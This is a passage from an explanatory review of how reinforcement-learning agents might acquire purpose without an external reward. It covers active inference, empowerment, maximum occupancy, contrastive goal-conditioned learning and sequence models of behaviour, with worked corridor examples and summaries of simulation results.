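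Da Costa and colleagues make the larger claim that expected free energy can be derived from physics. They start with the joint probability of everything the agent and its environment do, and assume that the agent's response to its environment is deterministic, as in classical mechanics. They interpret the probability of future events, given the history so far, as the agent's preferences. It follows that the agent's most likely actions are those with the lowest expected free energy.

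The result is very general because it assumes so little about what a preference is. The corridor agent prefers cell 5 in the sense that things tend to go there when the agent is around. A marble also responds deterministically to a tilted floor. The agent differs from the marble in that it controls some of its own states, and the derivation takes the division between controlled and uncontrolled states as given. Da Costa and colleagues note that one can rewrite any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions as an active inference agent with suitable models. This makes the framework useful for comparing theories, but it also means that successfully describing an agent as performing active inference is not evidence that the agent contains a target distribution.

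### Where the preferences come from

If agents choose their goals by a further preference, that preference needs an explanation too, and so on without end. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), Amir and colleagues try to escape this regress by asking how useful the telic states that a goal creates would be. They call a set of telic states controllable if the agent can reach every one of them through a finite number of limited changes to its policy. If some state is out of reach, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one and revises the goal to include it. In the opening of a chess game, for example, checkmate is too remote to guide a move, so a player does better to aim at controlling the centre.

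This explains well why agents adopt sub-goals, but less well why anyone prefers water to sand, since the two preferences could produce telic states that are equally easy to reach. An agent that was indifferent between all experiences would have just one telic state and would always be in it. Controllability therefore has to be weighed against some demand for detail, which is how Amir and colleagues treat the choice of goal.

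The designer of an active inference agent usually supplies its preferences. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists three ways to do this. The designer can specify preferred observations, which is hard when the observations are as complex as camera images. The designer can also specify preferred internal states of the agent, or reuse the reward function from an existing reinforcement learning task. Reusing a reward function is convenient, but the agent's purpose then comes from a reward.

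*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested how much it matters how preferences are specified. The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. Some had hard preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had soft preferences that spread it over several. Half of the agents also had a separate preference for each time step, which marked out a route, while the rest had only the final goal. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes.

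With hard preferences and a marked route, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and a route, some still failed occasionally. Agents without a route learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. However, they found all six shortest paths and learned more about how the grid worked, so they might cope better if something blocked a path. The agents with hard preferences and a route had less to work out than the others because their designers had already put most of the solution into the preferences.

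### Learning to like the familiar

Agents can also learn their preferences from experience. In the simplest method, the agent counts how often each kind of outcome occurs, starting from an initial count, and uses the proportions as its preferred distribution. Suppose the counts for a hole, a Frisbee and plain ice each start at 1, and the agent then falls into the hole seven times. The counts are now 8, 1 and 1, so the preferred probability of the hole is 0.8. A plan that leads to the hole has a risk of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, compared with ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for a plan that leads to the Frisbee. The agent therefore heads for the hole, which raises the hole's count again.

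Sajid and colleagues found this in simulations of a small frozen lake, where the usual task is to find the Frisbee and avoid the hole. Agents that began with no preferences came to seek either the hole or the Frisbee, depending on which they kept encountering. In a further simulation, an agent that was also learning about the lake explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues do not regard this as a failure because, in their view, an agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up, whatever the game's designer intended.

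In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues later gave a similar mechanism to agents with neural networks. On a larger lake that never changed, agents that learned preferences over states came to stay within a small, familiar area. When the researchers rearranged the lake every 20 steps, the agents explored widely, but when it changed at every step, they went back to heading for one of two favoured places. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there.

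These are some of the clearest cases of an agent getting a purpose from its own history without a reward. The purpose is also more than a habit by Abel and Ho's test. A hole-seeker plans with a model of the lake, so if it learned that the hole had moved, it would go to the new place. But the method gives an agent no way to find that its usual condition is bad for it. An animal that learned its preferences by counting would come to prefer hunger if it had been hungry most of its life. Real animals in that position look for food, which suggests that at least some of their preferences have a source other than frequency, such as the set points that evolution gave them.

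The method also carries a practical danger because, as Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge, a designer without a reward function has no clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using the method in applications such as autonomous vehicles unless someone first establishes precise preferences under supervision.

### What information contributes

Expected free energy includes curiosity as well as preferences, but on the frozen lake curiosity gives an agent without preferences a purpose only briefly. The Frisbee is in one of two places and the hole is in the other, so visiting either place tells the agent where both are. Each visit yields the same information, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, so an agent driven only by curiosity has no reason to choose the Frisbee. Sajid, Ball and colleagues' agents without preferences found it about half the time, while agents that preferred it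 found it in nearly every episode. Once the curious agents knew the layout, they had little left to learn, and their behaviour was no longer directed.

Curiosity could still help an agent find the best way to achieve its goal, but Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) proved in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the standard version does this badly. After N tries of an action, the agent's error in estimating the action's value shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but the information it expects from another try shrinks as 1/N. After 10,000 tries, the error is on the scale of 1/100 and the expected information on the scale of 1/10,000. The agent can therefore lose interest in the best action while still underestimating its value, and may never try it again.

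Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it to the range of values at stake corrects the mismatch. But if the reward is fixed, Kandemir and Çelikok's guarantee for the corrected agent is no better than the one for an established method that explores according to its uncertainty about value. The corrected agent has an advantage when goals depend on the data it has already collected, as they do for an animal whose set points adapt to its experience. The established method can then get stuck never choosing the best action, while the corrected agent keeps exploring enough to serve whatever goal arises. Some other reinforcement learning methods share this advantage because they too track uncertainty about the world as a whole.

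An agent that learns its preferences by counting is in this position because its goals come from its own history. Better exploration would help it find the quickest way to the hole but would not give it a reason to prefer the Frisbee.

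## Purpose from control over the environment

An agent that learns to prefer whatever it meets most often may come to seek a hole in the ice if it often falls into one. Another way to do without reward is to base the agent's preferences on what it can do rather than on what has happened to it. Some situations leave more courses of action open than others, and an agent could prefer these without anyone telling it what to do there.

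### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it as

E(s) = max I(A; O), over all probability distributions for A

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and O is the observation that follows the last of them. The mutual information I is the amount that knowing the actions tells one about the observation:

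I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ k bits when there are k equally likely possibilities. Empowerment is high when the agent can bring about many different observations and its actions reliably determine which one it gets. If a trapdoor dropped the agent into a random cell regardless of its action, its empowerment would be zero even though five outcomes were possible.

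Moves in the corridor are deterministic, so H(O | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. From cell 3, the agent can reach cells 2, 3 and 4 in one step, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. From cell 5, it can reach only cells 4 and 5, which gives 1 bit.

| Cell | Empowerment over one step | Over two steps | Over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
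| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 |

An agent that sought empowerment over one or two steps would leave the ends of the corridor, whereas the agent in the records walks to cell 5 and stays there. With a four-step horizon, the first agent could reach every cell from anywhere, so it would have no reason to move. The designer chooses this horizon, much as a designer of rewards chooses the discount. Eysenbach and Ji link empowerment to centrality more generally in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, so the pull towards the middle is not limited to corridors.

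Empowerment is also hard to estimate from recorded histories. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy the agent follows. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) separates potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have, from effective empowerment, the influence it has under a particular policy. The recorded agent always moves right in cell 3, so its effective empowerment there is zero, although its potential empowerment is 1.58 bits. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes estimators that compare the actions in stored data with the states that followed. These estimators would return zero for every cell in the corridor records. Estimating potential empowerment would require histories in which the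 agent tried other actions, or a model of the corridor.

### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent can have many options and use none of them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to use them, by spreading out over as many future paths of actions and states as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. A history's return is

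R = −Σ γᵗ [α ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + β ln p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The less probable an action or transition is, the more it adds to a path's occupancy. The weights α and β set how much variety in actions and in outcomes counts, respectively. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only measure that varies smoothly, assigns higher values to rarer paths and makes the occupancy of a long path the sum of the occupancies of its parts. The occupancies add because a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums.

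Averaging over histories turns the logarithms into entropies, and the value of a state obeys a Bellman equation:

V(s) = αH(A | s) + βE[H(S′ | s, a)] + γE[V(s′)]

Most of the simulations set α = 1 and β = 0, so that only variety in actions counts. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γE[V(s′)]), and the best achievable value is

V*(s) = ln Σₐ exp(γE[V*(s′) | s, a])

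In the corridor every cell offers three actions, if pushing against a wall counts as one. With γ = 0.9, every cell has a value of ln 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.99, and the agent moves at random. If cell 1 is instead a fatal pit, its value is 0, because a dead agent can only remain dead and generates no more entropy. Cells 2 to 5 then have values of 9.83, 10.40, 10.63 and 10.72. In cell 2 the agent moves right 63% of the time, stays 37% of the time and steps into the pit less than once in 18,000 tries, although there is no explicit penalty for death. Food becomes attractive in the same way, because an agent that runs out of energy can no longer vary its actions.

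Cell 5 is now the best one to be in, as in the records. But the agent would still leave it about a third of the time, whereas the recorded agent never does.

The principle is sensitive to what the designer counts as an action. If cell 5 contained ten buttons that did nothing, the agent would have thirteen actions there, twelve of which would keep it in the cell. It would leave less than once in thirteen steps. The buttons would not affect its empowerment, because pressing them would make no observable difference.

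### What the simulated agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first put an agent in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent roamed through all four rooms when its energy was high and went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food stayed near one source most of the time, even after the researchers gave it enough random actions to match the first agent's survival. An agent that only moved at random soon starved.

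In a second simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The occupancy-seeking mouse lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without being given a task. When it could starve and started far from the food, it went straight to the food before wandering off.

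These results are good evidence that one objective can produce both varied and directed behaviour, but some of the descriptions go further than the evidence. In one simulation, the agent could open a gate that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the gate open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly always with β = 1, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism. However, the pet's freedom affected the agent's behaviour only because the designers had included the pet's position in the agent's state. A randomly moving object in the pet's place would have had a similar effect.

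In the four rooms, an agent that maximised empowerment over five steps went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. An active inference agent also kept to a small part of the grid. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, when nothing in the environment is random, their active inference agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

Kiefer objects that the comparison was unfair to active inference, because the agents could see everything and so had nothing to be curious about. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, partly meet this objection with a new comparison. Their agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. The active inference agent strongly disfavoured zero energy but otherwise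 had no preference among places or energy levels.

The active inference agent settled beside one food source, where it could both eat and learn. Making its choices more random led it to explore, but it then died sooner. At a setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy-seeking agent, it travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy-seeking agent. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but this is weak evidence against empowerment because the agent looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. The researchers accepted this limit because a longer horizon would have taken far more computation. They also expect an active inference agent to explore more where the uncertainty is not concentrated around the food.

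Kiefer's deeper objection concerns death. In the simulations, death is a state with no entropy, but when a real animal dies its body decays and its matter disperses, so physical entropy rises. An agent that valued entropy as such ought to find death attractive. It avoids death only because someone has already separated the agent's actions from the rest of the world, and counts only variety that passes through those actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote reply that the survival drive emerges from the treatment of terminal states, which seems to concede the point. The principle can explain why an agent with a given set of actions stays alive to use them, but it assumes that there is already an agent.

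### Balancing a pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested the drives on a cart with a hinged pole. An agent failed if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The occupancy-seeking agent swung the pole from side to side, while the empowerment agent kept it near upright.

In a debate summarised on the website Sensorimotor AI, the neuroscientist Fritz Sommer later used the same task to argue that empowerment is "too compulsive" to be a general principle. Someone balancing a pole wants it to stay still, so their actions and what they see carry little information about each other. Describing them as maximising that information is therefore wrong.

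The simulation shows that an agent can balance the pole by seeking empowerment, and the difference between potential and effective empowerment explains how. A small push can send an upright pole either way, so the agent's potential empowerment is high there, even when a skilled balancer hardly uses it. Sommer's argument is therefore wrong about where the drive leads, but his wider doubt remains, because the upright position happens to be both the goal of the task and the position that gives the agent the most control. If the task were to let the pole hang still, the same drive would work against the task, as it does in cell 5 of the corridor.

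Sommer proposes curiosity as a drive. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 2* (2025), he thinks agents choose the actions they expect to learn most from, as a scientist chooses experiments. He conceded in the later debate that empowerment matters in some contexts. His opponent, Thomas Ringstrom, considered it indispensable because he knew of no other information-theoretic measure that explains how a thing becomes valuable to an agent in a particular situation. Without such a measure, he argued, an agent with several competing values has no principled way to weigh them.

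### Planning without a value function

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) built an agent on this idea. Its simulated body can fall into a state it cannot leave, such as death, unless the agent keeps pursuing goals. The agent first predicts what would happen if it pursued each goal, then uses empowerment to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, give the fuller version of the planning method. Let g be the probability that an action achieves the goal at this step, and c the probability that it breaks no constraint, such as running out of water. The best chance of eventually succeeding from state s is

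κ(s) = maxₐ {g·c + (1 − g)·c·E[κ(s′)]}

The agent either succeeds now or carries on safely and succeeds later. If several actions give the same chance of success, it takes the one with the shortest expected time. It also records the probability of finishing in each state at each time.

In the slippery corridor, where one move in ten fails, an agent in cell 3 needs two successful moves to reach cell 5. It arrives after two steps with probability 0.9² = 0.81, after three with probability 0.162 and after four with probability 0.024. If its battery lasts three steps, its chance of arriving in time is 0.81 + 0.162 = 0.972. A value function would compress these arrival times and their probabilities into one number. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the value of cell 3 is 0.79, the same as for a 79% chance of arriving immediately. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), Ringstrom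 called value functions mere "scorecards" for this reason in a debate talk.

An agent can also chain the predictions, because each policy starts at the state and time where the previous one finished. Ringstrom and Schrater's example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend. It needs a key to open a mountain pass and must drink on the way. It can work out each leg separately and then search for an order that keeps it alive. A reward-maximising agent could do the same if its state included its water level and the items it carried, and one can extract arrival times from its policy afterwards. The advantage of chaining is that the agent can reuse the parts when the task changes. The search can still grow exponentially with the number of goals, and Ringstrom and Schrater have not yet worked out plans that adapt to chance events along the way.

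The agent prefers the plan that would most increase its empowerment from its current level. Suppose cell 5 of the corridor contains a key to a door in the left-hand wall, with three more cells beyond it. Starting from cell 1, an agent without the key can reach four cells within three steps, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. With the key it can reach seven, which gives it 2.81 bits. This gain of 0.81 bits gives the agent a reason to walk to cell 5 that it would not have in the corridor without a key, but it gives the agent no reason to stay there.

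Ringstrom and Schrater calculated the value of a key in this way on a simulated map. The key was valuable only near the door when the agent considered sequences of three single moves, but it was valuable everywhere when the agent considered sequences of whole tasks. Ringstrom similarly explains the panic of losing a passport as a response to a sudden, large drop in what one can do next. That is plausible for passports, but people also give up options on purpose, as when someone takes a monastic vow.

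### Coherence

Empowerment and occupancy both assume a description of the agent's state. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) considers agents that have to construct one. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov state, which summarises the relevant history. An agent without one may have to write things down, tidy its desk or otherwise arrange its surroundings so that it can act well. One example is Otto, from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember the address of a museum. Another example is the expert Tetris player who turns a piece on the screen instead of mentally.

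Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that such actions may, and should, end up maximising reward, but deny that reward maximisation drives them. Otto gets no reward when he writes a note, and the benefit may come much later in a situation that looks unrelated. A standard learner would treat most of that connection as noise, and might discover note-taking only by luck. The researchers conclude that something else must produce the behaviour, and propose a drive towards coherence, a good fit between the agent and its environment. Their position refines the thesis of "Reward is enough", which Precup also co-wrote and which they now think is "not quite enough" for agents without a Markov state.

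The distinction matters for any attempt to recover purpose from behaviour, because a reward that fits the records perfectly may have played no part in producing them. The argument for a second drive is less convincing. It shows that ordinary reward learning is a poor way to acquire the habit of taking notes, but Otto could have acquired it in some other way and still take notes to get to the museum.

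Their mathematical proposal is to use complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. A feature of the environment, φ, and the weight the agent gives it, w, then combine as

w*φ = |w||φ| (cos Δ + i sin Δ)

where w* is the complex conjugate of w and Δ is the difference between the two angles. The real part is the value that the agent tries to increase, and the imaginary part represents confusion. If |w| = 2, |φ| = 3 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 3. If the agent rearranges its notes or its understanding until the angles match, the real part rises to 6 although no reward has arrived. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not want coherence to be just another reward to maximise. But in this scheme the agent still maximises a number that coherence increases, so it is hard to see how the behaviour would differ. They leave the algorithms for later work, and until someone builds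 one the proposal is more a way of thinking than a tested theory.

They also suggest that an agent could keep increasing both its empowerment and its plasticity (how far observations can influence its actions) by reshaping its surroundings. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a limit to this, since Abel has proved that no agent can maximise both at once.

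### From a general drive to a particular purpose

All of these drives can prepare an agent to act without determining what it should do, just as a tidy desk is equally useful for writing a love letter and filling in a tax return. At the end of the debate series, the participants designed an imaginary Mars rover, each contributing one component. One chose empowerment, and others added a sense of time and sensors for the rover's internal condition. Sensorimotor AI concluded that the rover would survive but "doesn't yet know what to do".

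A general drive also does not equip an agent equally well for every purpose it might later acquire. In one family of methods, an agent practises skills that an observer could tell apart by their outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that these methods do not learn a best skill for every possible reward.

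Defenders of the maximum occupancy principle can answer that an agent's specific purposes come from its circumstances. The hungry agent goes to the corner because the food is there, without needing a separate goal of reaching the corner. This answer works well for purposes that serve survival or freedom of movement, but less well for the corridor records, in which an agent gives up its options and stays at one end with no food or threat to explain it.

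Sutton, who would start from reward, also thinks these drives leave the problem unsolved. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) grant that standard reinforcement learning takes its criteria of success from outside the agent, and that intrinsic drives bring those criteria closer to the agent. But they judge that no existing system has criteria that arise from its own organisation, as a living thing's do from its need to maintain itself.

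Ringstrom gives the most developed answer in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, arguing that empowerment over whole tasks could generate goals throughout an agent's life. An agent's gains depend on the skills and knowledge it has already built up, so two agents with the same drive but different histories would come to want different things. A pianist gains more from a new piano sonata than a violinist does, because she already has most of the skills it requires. This could explain why she continues with the piano instead of taking up the violin, but not why she chose the piano in the first place, if both instruments would have opened up equally many possibilities.

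## Learning to reach goals from the agent's own past

Researchers have found several ways to extract skills from stored interaction. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, someone specifies the state to reach, and a single policy π(a | s, g) covers every goal g. The designer doesn't have to write a separate reward for each task, because every history contains an example of how to reach the states that occur in it.

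### Relabelling failures

Suppose a designer commands the corridor agent to reach cell 5. It starts in cell 2, moves right twice and then stays in cell 4. The attempt failed, but the history still demonstrates how to get from cell 2 to cell 4. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method that uses such histories. The program stores each history with its original goal and again with a goal that the agent did reach, such as the final state. Each step earns a reward of 0 if it leaves the agent at the goal and −1 otherwise. With cell 5 as the goal, the three steps earn −1, −1 and −1, so the agent can't tell which of them were useful. With cell 4 as the goal, they earn −1, 0 and 0.

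The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do in the corridor. It requires an off-policy learning method, one that can improve a policy using actions chosen by a different policy.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of switches. The agent could flip one switch at a time and had to match a random target pattern. Fifty switches have more than 10¹⁵ patterns, so an agent that tries them at random will almost never succeed. A standard learner could match patterns of up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The researchers also simulated a robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a point in the air. The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The arm also learned faster when it practised many goals, even if the researchers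 cared about only one.

Relabelling still uses a reward, which the program computes from a designer's test of whether a state satisfies a goal. Writing this test is much less work than designing a reward that guides the arm towards the box, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the simple test also worked better. But the test determines which outcomes count as the same. In the pushing task, a box within 7 centimetres of the target was a success whichever way up it was.

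### Contrastive reinforcement learning

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that, without computing a reward, trains a classifier to distinguish states that followed an action from states that merely occurred somewhere in the agent's past.

The program draws a state s from the stored histories, together with the action a that the agent took there. It then draws two more states. One comes from later in the same history, after a delay of k steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so the average delay is ten steps if γ = 0.9. The other follows some randomly chosen point in the stored histories and has no special connection to s and a. The classifier gives each candidate state g a score

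f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

where φ and ψ are neural networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. The score is high when the two lists point in the same direction. The function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts the score into a probability that g really did follow, and training maximises

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where g⁺ is the state that followed and g⁻ is the random one.

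Let p(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as a state that followed, and p(g) the probability of drawing it at random. The classifier sees the two kinds of state equally often, so the correct probability that g followed is p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)]. Setting σ(f) equal to this gives the best possible score:

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

To reach a goal, the agent picks the action with the highest score. Since p(g) is the same for every action, this is the action that makes the goal most likely to follow.

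The histories need not contain any purposeful behaviour. Suppose the corridor agent has wandered for a long time, choosing left, stay and right equally often. It has spent equal time in all five cells, so p(cell 5) = 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the scores in cell 4 for reaching cell 5 are as follows.

| Action in cell 4 | Probability that the later state is cell 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.438 | 0.78 |
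| stay | 0.251 | 0.23 |
| left | 0.148 | −0.30 |

An agent commanded to reach cell 5 therefore moves right. If it were commanded to reach cell 1, the same histories would make it move left. The agent can learn how to reach any cell from aimless wandering, but the wandering does not favour one cell over another.

The scores reflect how the agent behaved in the past, so a narrow bridge would score poorly if the agent usually fell off it, even if a more careful agent could cross. The method therefore repeatedly trains the classifier, improves the policy and collects new histories. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that each round improves the policy, up to a bounded error, if there are finitely many states and actions and the classifier is perfect. The proof also assumes that the method discards histories that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the state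 it reached. Discarding them sometimes hurt performance, so the main experiments used a version that the proof does not cover.

They also proved that e to the power of the score is proportional to an action's value under a reward for reaching the goal. The program never has to calculate that reward, but learning to reach goals may still be reward maximization written in other notation.

Only the contrastive method learned the hardest robot-arm task, moving an object from one bin to another, from direct measurements. It succeeded less than half the time when learning from camera images, but the competing methods made no progress. Another experiment is closer to the question of what one can recover from a record, because the agents learned to steer a simulated four-legged robot through mazes from a fixed set of histories, without collecting any of their own. Contrastive learning, with an extra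 term that kept the agent close to the recorded actions, beat every competitor on five of the six datasets.

### A single distant goal

An agent can only relabel states it has visited, so it seems unable to learn to reach a goal very far from any of them. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tested this on three robot-arm tasks (putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg in a hole) and a spiral maze. In each task, they gave the agent the same difficult goal on every attempt. It received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to attempt, although its policy training also used other states from its past as goals.

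Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each robot task or 400,000 attempts at the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the box, 9,329 with the bins, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It did better than both an agent that practised on a mixture of easy and hard goals chosen by people and a standard learner whose reward increased as it approached success.

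The robot first learned to move its hand, then to nudge objects and finally to pick them up. It also flipped the lid over and pushed the block far from the target bin. Separate runs led to different solutions. One agent pressed the block against the side of the bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and dropped it gently.

These early attempts show why it can be hard to infer a purpose from behaviour. The commanded goal was the same from the first attempt, but for thousands of attempts the robot's behaviour was poor evidence of it. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the robot wanted to flip lids.

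Liu and colleagues could not fully explain why the method explores so well. Training the policy only on the difficult goal made it worse, so the agent was not simply specialising in that goal. Exploration failed when they replaced the representations φ and ψ with one network that took the state, action and goal together. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) proposes that the agent heads for states whose current representations resemble the goal's, as if it received an implicit reward for the resemblance. When an attempt fails, training makes the representations of the states the agent visited less similar to the goal's, so it looks elsewhere next time.

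This kind of exploration still depends on the choice of goal. When Liu and colleagues set an unreachable place in a maze as the goal, the agent appeared to head towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

### Much deeper networks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with far more layers and counted how many of 1,000 steps each agent spent near its goal.

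| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easier version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Adding layers often improved performance abruptly. The humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target with 4 layers but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. The designers had specified where the humanoid should be but not how it should get there, so vaulting met the goal as well as walking around the wall.

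To find out what the extra layers contributed, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same histories, collected by a third network. The deep network learned much more than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Extra layers therefore could not make up for narrow experience, but they did help agents combine experiences. Agents trained only on goals up to 3 units from their start sometimes reached the hardest goals in a maze spanning 6 units, provided they had 64 layers.

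The gains from depth mostly disappeared when agents had to learn from a fixed set of histories. In two of three such tests, moving from 4 layers to 64 made performance drastically worse. Depth seems to help mainly when the agent can collect the experience it lacks, which someone studying a finished record cannot do. The deep agents also did not outperform a standard reward-based learner in the two humanoid mazes. Training with 1,024 layers took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

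*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares contrastive learning with learning from detailed rewards, and contrasts "goal engineering" with reward engineering. Goals can take some engineering. A designer who wanted the humanoid to arrive on its feet would have to include its posture in the goal, and one who cared how it travelled might need to specify more than a final state.

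### Sequence models of histories

A sequence model learns the probability of each item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with text. Applied to histories, it can learn how the agent tends to act, and one can make it purposeful by asking how the agent acted in histories that went on to reach g. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s) · p(g | s, a)

For the wandering agent in cell 4 and the goal of cell 5, this gives moving right a probability of 52%, staying 30% and moving left 18%. An agent that imitates its own successes does better than one that wanders, but it also copies the detours that happened to end well. The contrastive agent always moves right because it picks the action with the highest score. This difference may partly explain why contrastive learning succeeded 54% of the time in one of the largest mazes that Eysenbach and colleagues used, while imitation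 of relabelled histories succeeded 37% of the time.

Some records omit the actions, as a video of someone walking omits the commands to the muscles. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences*, treat the actions as hidden and add up the ways in which each new state could have come about:

p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, …, sₜ) = Σₐ π(a | s₀, …, sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a)

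Maximum-likelihood learning looks for the policy that makes the observed states most probable. Qin and colleagues define the reward for each step as the logarithm of that step's probability. Apart from a term for the starting state, these rewards sum to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so maximising likelihood and maximising expected return lead to the same policy.

Suppose an observer sees the agent pass through cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the ordinary corridor, where moves never fail. A policy that moves right 90% of the time scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 for each of the three moves, or −0.316 in total. A policy that always moves right scores 0, the highest possible total.

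If the reward also includes the logarithm of the action's probability, this is a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent's objective includes the unpredictability of its actions as well as return, and the agent follows a Boltzmann policy. The theorem assumes knowledge of how actions change the state and access to the true distribution of the demonstrated sequences. Even then, the usual maximum-entropy algorithms can solve the problem only under further conditions.

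This neatly links predicting behaviour to maximising reward, but the reward explains little because it comes from the policy being trained and measures how well that policy predicts the next state. One could construct the same kind of reward from a record of the marble rolling down the tilted floor.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether their model could learn a purpose that depends on the past. The demonstrations were smooth cubic curves, like the path a car might follow to keep its passengers comfortable. Continuing such a curve requires the last four positions. A model that used only the current position failed, while models that used the last four or six succeeded.

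When the researchers then gave their model a destination, it took a curved path with unnecessary detours, whereas a planner with a hand-written Markov reward took the shortest one. They compare this to over-imitation in children, who copy pointless steps when opening a transparent puzzle box that chimpanzees open more directly. The sequences alone do not show whether the demonstrator also wanted a smooth ride or only wanted to arrive, so they do not settle whether the model was right to curve.

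### Early experience

Qin and colleagues' agent used its own experience only to learn what its actions do, and imitated a demonstrator's behaviour. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, make more use of the agent's own actions. They study language agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as clicks on a website. These agents often have no reward available, because a website may accept a form without showing whether every field is correct.

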